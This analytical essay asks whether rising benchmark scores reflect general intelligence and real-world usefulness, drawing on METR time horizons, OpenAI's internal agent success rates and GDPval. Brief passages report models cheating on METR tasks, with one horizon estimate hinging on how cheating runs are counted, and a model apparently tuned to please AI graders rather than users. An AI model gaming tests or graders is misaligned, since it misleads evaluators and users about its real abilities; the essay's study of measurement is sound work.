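Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, which is some support for them, although Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own progress.

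An acceleration at Anthropic is therefore likely, and a doubling is plausible but far from certain. Such an acceleration is evidence of faster gains on well-specified tasks at one company, but it does not show how much of those gains is general.

### The case for a large gain

The best-known argument that language models made a large step towards general intelligence comes from Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research. For *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they spent months with an early version of GPT-4. Their reasoning has roughly this form:

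1. A generally intelligent system can solve new and difficult problems in many unrelated fields.
2. GPT-4 solved difficult problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, often about as well as people.
3. Many of the problems were new to it, so it was not simply recalling the answers.
4. Earlier systems could not do this.
5. GPT-4 is therefore a large advance, and an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence.

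The first premise is that general intelligence depends mostly on the range of tasks a system can handle. Bubeck and colleagues started from a definition that 52 psychologists had signed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning quickly from experience. They reported that GPT-4 was weak at planning and could not learn from experience as the definition requires, which is why they wrote of "sparks" of general intelligence.

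The second premise has become much easier to defend. In 2023 it rested largely on selected examples, and Bubeck and colleagues admitted their approach was informal and somewhat subjective. By June 2026 the leading model was about 35 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, which combines dozens of benchmarks. Scores rose on nearly all of them, and doubts about any one benchmark don't explain that.

The weak point was the premise that the tasks were new to the model. Bubeck and colleagues invented odd requests, such as a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes, or a drawing of a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams. They then deleted the unicorn's horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which it did in the right place. This is reasonable evidence that the model had connected the code with the parts of an animal. But nobody outside OpenAI knew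 what was in the training data, and other researchers could not test the same early version of the model. Results on private games such as ARC-AGI-3 support this premise better than anything available in 2023.

The fourth premise clearly holds for Watson, which could neither draw a unicorn in code nor write a sonnet. It is less clear for GPT-3, which could already attempt most kinds of request but did many of them badly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 more in how well it did tasks than in the range of tasks it could attempt.

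The argument that higher scores show a gain in breadth is strong, and the evidence for it has improved since Bubeck and colleagues made it. Whether higher scores also show a gain in the ability to learn something new depends almost entirely on how new the tasks really were.

### The case against

A high score on a task that seems to require general intelligence may not show that a system has any. Armstrong points out in *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence* that AI researchers in earlier decades would have expected a *Jeopardy!* champion to need general intelligence, but Watson won without it, using large amounts of data and clever algorithms. Armstrong suspects that a narrow system built for the purpose might pass even the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human in conversation.

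One step in this argument doesn't transfer easily to language models. We know that Watson lacked general intelligence because it failed at almost everything else. A critic who says that language models pass their tests without general intelligence needs similar evidence that the models fail at a wide range of tasks, or fail in ways that reveal a shortcut.

The number of different tests matters too. Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass a test 90 per cent of the time, and a system without general intelligence would pass it half the time. One pass multiplies the odds in favour of general intelligence by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. Ten passes on independent tests with the same pass rates multiply them by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. But if a system could pass all ten through one shortcut, such as having read a huge amount of similar text, the tests are not independent, and the ten passes together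 may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The dispute over language models is largely about how many independent tests they have passed.

Armstrong's comparison with autism favours the models. People with mild autism may have impaired social skills that their general ability can't always make up for, but they can still be general intelligences. By the same reasoning, a model that miscounts coffee mugs in a photograph might still have a good deal of general intelligence. Isolated failures and successes are both weak evidence about a model's generality.

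In his letter *AGI Progress Report*, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, quoted a 2011 IBM promotional video that promised Watson would apply to "all sorts of applications in the world". People overestimated what Watson, and later the Go program AlphaGo, had shown, and Ng thought they were likely to make the same mistake with language models. He called the latest advances one year of "wildly exciting progress" on a journey that might take 50 or 100 years.

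The historical parallel is a good reason to be cautious about predictions, but it is weak evidence about the present. IBM's promise failed because Watson needed new engineering for every field, which language models already do without. Ng's estimate of one year's progress out of 50 or 100 also requires knowing how far away the goal is, and nobody has a scale that extends that far. If METR is right about Anthropic, the amount of progress made in a calendar year has also changed.

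Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a higher score counts as a gain only if the system needed less data and built-in knowledge to reach it. Language models learn from vastly more text than any person reads, but his formula counts only information relevant to the task, so a trillion words about cooking would not count against a model on a chess problem. Nobody can compute the formula's terms, so it can't be used to determine whether GPT-5 is more or less intelligent than GPT-4. Chollet's puzzles and games are the practical substitute, and the models of 2026 have improved greatly on them. Someone who accepts his definition should therefore regard part of the recent gain as real, excluding whatever came from training on similar puzzles.

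Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, doubts that the gains extend far enough. He has argued since at least 2018, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, that such networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. On this view, more data covers more cases without changing how the system works. An extreme example is the lookup table that can play any game with enough stored examples. Marcus's account explains why altered problems lowered models' scores. It doesn't explain as well why scores rose on private games that models had never seen, unless the models had practiced on very similar games, which only the developers could confirm.

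Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models had beaten humans on a reading test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Few people now think that score marked a large gain in general intelligence.

### Shifting standards

Defenders of the models often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives chess and *Jeopardy!* as examples. It argues that fifty years earlier, few people would have said that someone could play chess without intelligence. After Deep Blue beat the world champion, critics dismissed chess as "just a game" with a finite number of positions, and when Watson won at *Jeopardy!*, they called that a parlour trick.

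Critics can have good reasons to change a test, however. People believed that chess needed general intelligence because every good chess player they knew had it. Deep Blue showed that a computer without general intelligence could play well by searching enormous numbers of positions. That evidence justified no longer using chess as a test of general intelligence. Complaints about changing a test are fair when a critic drops it without identifying the shortcut a system used to pass it, or would accept no result at all.

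Lists that critics made beforehand of things AI could not do are the best check on whether a higher score amounts to a large gain in general intelligence. The blog post goes through a list of four such things that a writer named Toews made in 2021.

| Failure listed in 2021 | The post's assessment of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Common sense, such as inferring that a man who ordered a steak ate one | Mostly right |
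| Learning continuously | Adapts within a conversation but keeps nothing afterwards |
| Understanding cause and effect | Poor, but probably good enough for what Toews asked |
| Reasoning about ethics | Depends on whose ethics, and people can still trick it |

GPT-4 had thus overcome one of the four fairly clearly, and arguably another, within about three years. The first question is also flawed, according to the post, because a man who ordered a steak may have sent it back and eaten fish, so "steak" is only the most likely answer. The objection about continuous learning has held up best. Long-term memory was still GPT-5's main weakness on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, so a critic who still insists on continuous learning is not changing the standard.

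According to the post, the definition of "intelligent" is a matter of usage, which speakers could decide to change. That is true of the word, but the disagreement is also about facts that don't depend on the definition, such as whether a model can keep what it learned last week.

In 2022 Marcus publicly offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not pass at least three of five tests by 2029. The tests were to follow a film and explain what is happening in it, do the same for a novel, work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines from a description, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. A model that could do only the last two, where answers are easiest to verify, would not meet his standard, because Marcus did not think that success at one or two tests would show generality.

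## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that leading language models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, as Faisal recounts in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). That same week, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported a much lower figure for the company's own work, where its agents had completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figures can both be right, because METR and OpenAI gave models different tasks and timed people differently. But judging what models can do outside a test requires knowing how far the two results differ and why.

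### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. Until autumn 2026, METR calculated this from over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do each task as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours long. A model then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

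METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, to the model's results:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms make a step from one hour to two count as much as a step from ten hours to twenty.

If the best fit for a model gives H = 4 hours and β = 0.69, each doubling of the human time halves the model's odds of success.

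| Human time | Odds of success | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. The gap between the two depends on β. If β were half as large, the 50 per cent horizon would still be four hours, but the 80 per cent horizon would be 15 minutes.

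A four-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

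The time a task takes also has to come from one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, Watson's *Jeopardy!* match was a long series of tasks of a few seconds each, so even a perfect quiz machine would have a very short time horizon.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that success half the time is a low standard, because the main problem with language models has been their reliability. The example above supports his objection. The model in the table reaches a 99 per cent chance of success (odds of 99 to 1) only on tasks of about 2.4 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and faulty tasks would strongly affect the result. For example, if two tasks in a hundred are impossible, no model can reach 99 per cent.

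Earlier horizons rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show where it would fail.

Horizons also depend on which tasks are in the suite. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of some older models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Together, such changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. How METR counts runs in which a model cheats can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on this choice.

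### METR's report of November 2026

METR needed harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and they add in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones.

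The upward trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra is among the models that can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of the tasks the leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported for 2019 to 2025.

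Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in the old suite, where METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Long tasks are expensive to time. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, having three people spend a 40-hour week on one task would cost $18,000, and some of them might not finish.

An error in these estimates could affect the trend as well as the latest figure. Suppose METR's estimated times are right for four-hour tasks but double the true times for 40-hour tasks. A model family that seems to go from a 4-hour to a 40-hour horizon in a year has actually gone from 4 hours to 20, so its doubling time is 5.2 months, not 3.6. If every estimate were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong but the doubling time would be right.

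The finding that horizons are still growing quickly is much more reliable than the estimate of a working week. Estimates of how long people take could easily be off by a factor of two for work that nobody has timed, but these errors could create a false tenfold yearly rise only if they grew steadily with task length.

#### Tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues also included work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

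Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems slightly at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but presumably a design can be just about competent and still not be one that a busy research group would choose to run.

A result of zero useful designs is hard to judge without knowing how often people's designs would pass. If METR's staff would also reject nine out of ten proposals from experienced researchers, a dozen proposals of the same quality from a model would have a 28 per cent chance of all being rejected (0.9¹²). There were also only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, says much more work is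 needed.

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, and no program can check the choice of a research direction. This explains at most part of the contrast, because models can also struggle with open-ended work whose results are easy to check.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of progress for people and for agents. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can measure the training time, and since May 2024 contestants have cut it from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, very roughly, that people need 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record.

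For $10,000, people would have gained about 4 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person do equally well the "expenditure horizon". The agent does better for the money below that budget, and the person does better above it. METR's estimates of the horizon ran from $0 to $3,300.

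Speedrun participants had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A well-specified coding task involves much less time on failed ideas, because somebody has already established that a solution exists. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. The agents' models are older than those in the November report, so newer ones may do better.

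### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Critics of the time horizon have long said that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites several differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself described. A program scores every task, no task involves cooperating or competing with anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

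The differences between the benchmark and real work do not by themselves justify Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. A driving test also leaves out most of what happens on the road, and we would need accident records to find out whether it predicts safe driving. OpenAI has published the nearest equivalent to such records for its own research staff.

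| Time a person would need | Agents' success, March 2026 | Agents' success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are estimates of how often agents completed real tasks without help. Success varied even more between kinds of work than between task lengths. In the table below, the figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

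| Kind of work | Agents' success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

The lowest figure is for software, where benchmark scores are highest. A good score on coding benchmarks evidently doesn't guarantee success with a company's own large, unfamiliar systems.

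#### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the author and investor Ramez Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam thinks that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He also argues that the gap between predicted and real-world horizons is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

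A large part of the gap comes from timing people differently. METR's contractors are new to each task, whereas a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. METR accepts that its human times are probably too long for someone who already knows the code, and Naam says the difference could be as much as tenfold. If so, the remaining gap is only 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google, which is about two doublings, or six to seven months of progress at METR's latest rate. If familiarity saves only two-thirds of the time, the remaining gap is 11-fold to 14-fold, which is much harder to explain.

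The benchmark side of the comparison is also extrapolated. Naam uses a rule that the 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five ECI points, so if a model handles long tasks only as well as a typical model scoring five points lower, its horizon would be half the predicted length.

His claim about growth depends on choosing 80 per cent. We can roughly fit METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates for the two lengths of task if we treat every task in each group as having the group's geometric midpoint length (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

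| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

By this calculation, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks, and the curve became flatter.

However, the 80 per cent figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than any in the two groups. If agents had completed 33 per cent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35 per cent, the 80 per cent horizon would be 24 minutes, but the 50 per cent horizon would barely change. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore partly luck, especially since he raised OpenAI's success rates before making his estimate.

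Naam raised them because some failures aren't the agent's fault. Researchers sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests, and agents' tools can break. If this happened to a fifth of requests, whatever their length, a flawless agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time. An excellent but imperfect agent would fall below 80 per cent even on one-minute tasks, so it would have no 80 per cent horizon. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite. Naam's adjustment is the right response, but a small error in it could change an 80 per cent horizon a great deal.

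#### Which tasks reach the agents

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they are unlikely to choose ones they expect it to fail. The success rate across all research tasks would therefore be lower than the published rates, which strengthens Naam's case about the present level. But OpenAI warns that researchers may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

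Agents' average success rate on real work can fall even as they improve, if people start giving them more of the harder tasks. In an invented example, half of researchers' requests in March are for monitoring, where agents succeed 79 per cent of the time, and half are for a kind of coding where they succeed 25 per cent of the time. The average is 52 per cent. By October, agents are ten percentage points better at both, so researchers trust them with more of the coding, which now makes up 80 per cent of requests. The average falls to 46 per cent.

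Neither effect appears in METR's suite, because every model gets the same tasks. A fixed suite is better than workplace records for measuring change, though the records better measure how useful agents are at a given moment. To measure both, researchers could have agents from several dates attempt the same sample of old workplace requests, and have staff judge the results without knowing which agent did the work.

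Human involvement further complicates the comparison. OpenAI's rates are for tasks that agents finished by themselves, but people chose those tasks. The company's researchers said that nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came from people, though some who work on pre-training said they had developed solutions together with an agent. Infobae reports that METR heard something similar at Anthropic, where AI mainly assists with research rather than contributing fully autonomously.

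#### Useful despite failing

OpenAI's researchers still value their agents highly. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power. These choices were hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells the agents. But the median researcher also used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

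Agents that fail more than half the time can still be worth using if their failures are quick to detect. If an agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time on a task that would take a researcher three hours, it saves on average 0.46 × 180, or 83 minutes of work. The researcher gains about an hour overall if explaining the task and checking the result take 20 minutes, but loses seven minutes if they take 90.

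How useful a model is for real work depends as much on how long its output takes to check as on how often it succeeds. Checking a program can mean running its tests, but an expert may need most of an afternoon to judge whether a proposed evaluation is any good. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement, and people also gain less from each success at them because the results take longer to check.

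### Tests modelled on jobs

METR's main suite covers software and closely related fields, so even a perfect match with OpenAI's records would not show how well models do other work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a working week in software might have a horizon of only minutes in some other job.

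Comparisons between fields depend on estimates of how long tasks take people, which are often less reliable than METR's. *WeirdML time horizons* applies METR's method to the WeirdML benchmark, using language models' guesses of how long a researcher would take. It acknowledges that there are no real times to check the guesses against. It also assumes the researcher works without AI, whereas METR let people use language models on some of its tasks, which shortens their times and therefore METR's time horizons.

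Testers can avoid timing people by comparing a model's work directly with a professional's. OpenAI did this in 2025 with GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering design. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

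When OpenAI launched the test, graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert on just under 48 per cent of tasks. OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 at the end of that year. Because people built and graded the original test, it is better evidence about judgement than an automatically graded test would be. But OpenAI chose the tasks and sells some of the models tested, and graders disagreed on almost three comparisons in ten.

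GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, roughly as long as OpenAI's longer research tasks. Yet GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71 per cent of the GDPval tasks, while the stronger models of October 2026 completed only 35 per cent of the research tasks. The length of the work can't explain this gap. On GDPval, a model receives all the files it needs and a clear description of what to produce, and it submits its work once. It never has to find out what a client wants or work with a system that somebody else built. The two scores also use different standards of success, since a report can be better than a colleague's and still contain an error that would make it fail in use.

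Scores on GDPx, another benchmark modelled on jobs, were much lower, with a best result of 12 per cent in November 2026. This doesn't contradict the high scores on GDPval. A model's win rate against a person depends on how good that person's work is, and two tests of the same occupation can differ widely in how much they require and how strict the marking is.

Benchmark scores have criterion validity if they agree with outcomes outside the test, which here means that models with higher scores also do better at work. The evidence so far suggests that the two improve together. Between March and October 2026, benchmark scores rose and agents at OpenAI completed more of the tasks they received. But any two measures that rise over time will agree in this way, so a comparison of different models at the same date would be more convincing. Benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model will perform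 at work in absolute terms. A horizon of a working week does not mean that a model can take over an employee's week.

The results from jobs outside software are good evidence of breadth. In GDPval, professionals such as lawyers and nurses compared models' work with that of experienced colleagues, and no narrow system could have competed in 44 occupations. These results are weaker evidence that a model can do those jobs, most of which also involve other people, physical work or responsibility over months.

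OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra with strong results on a range of tests, including an internal second version of GDPval. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most early feedback from users has been negative. He finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. The user feedback is informal, and people with complaints may be more likely to post. Mowshowitz also thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. If he is right, its scores will be least trustworthy on tests graded by another language model.
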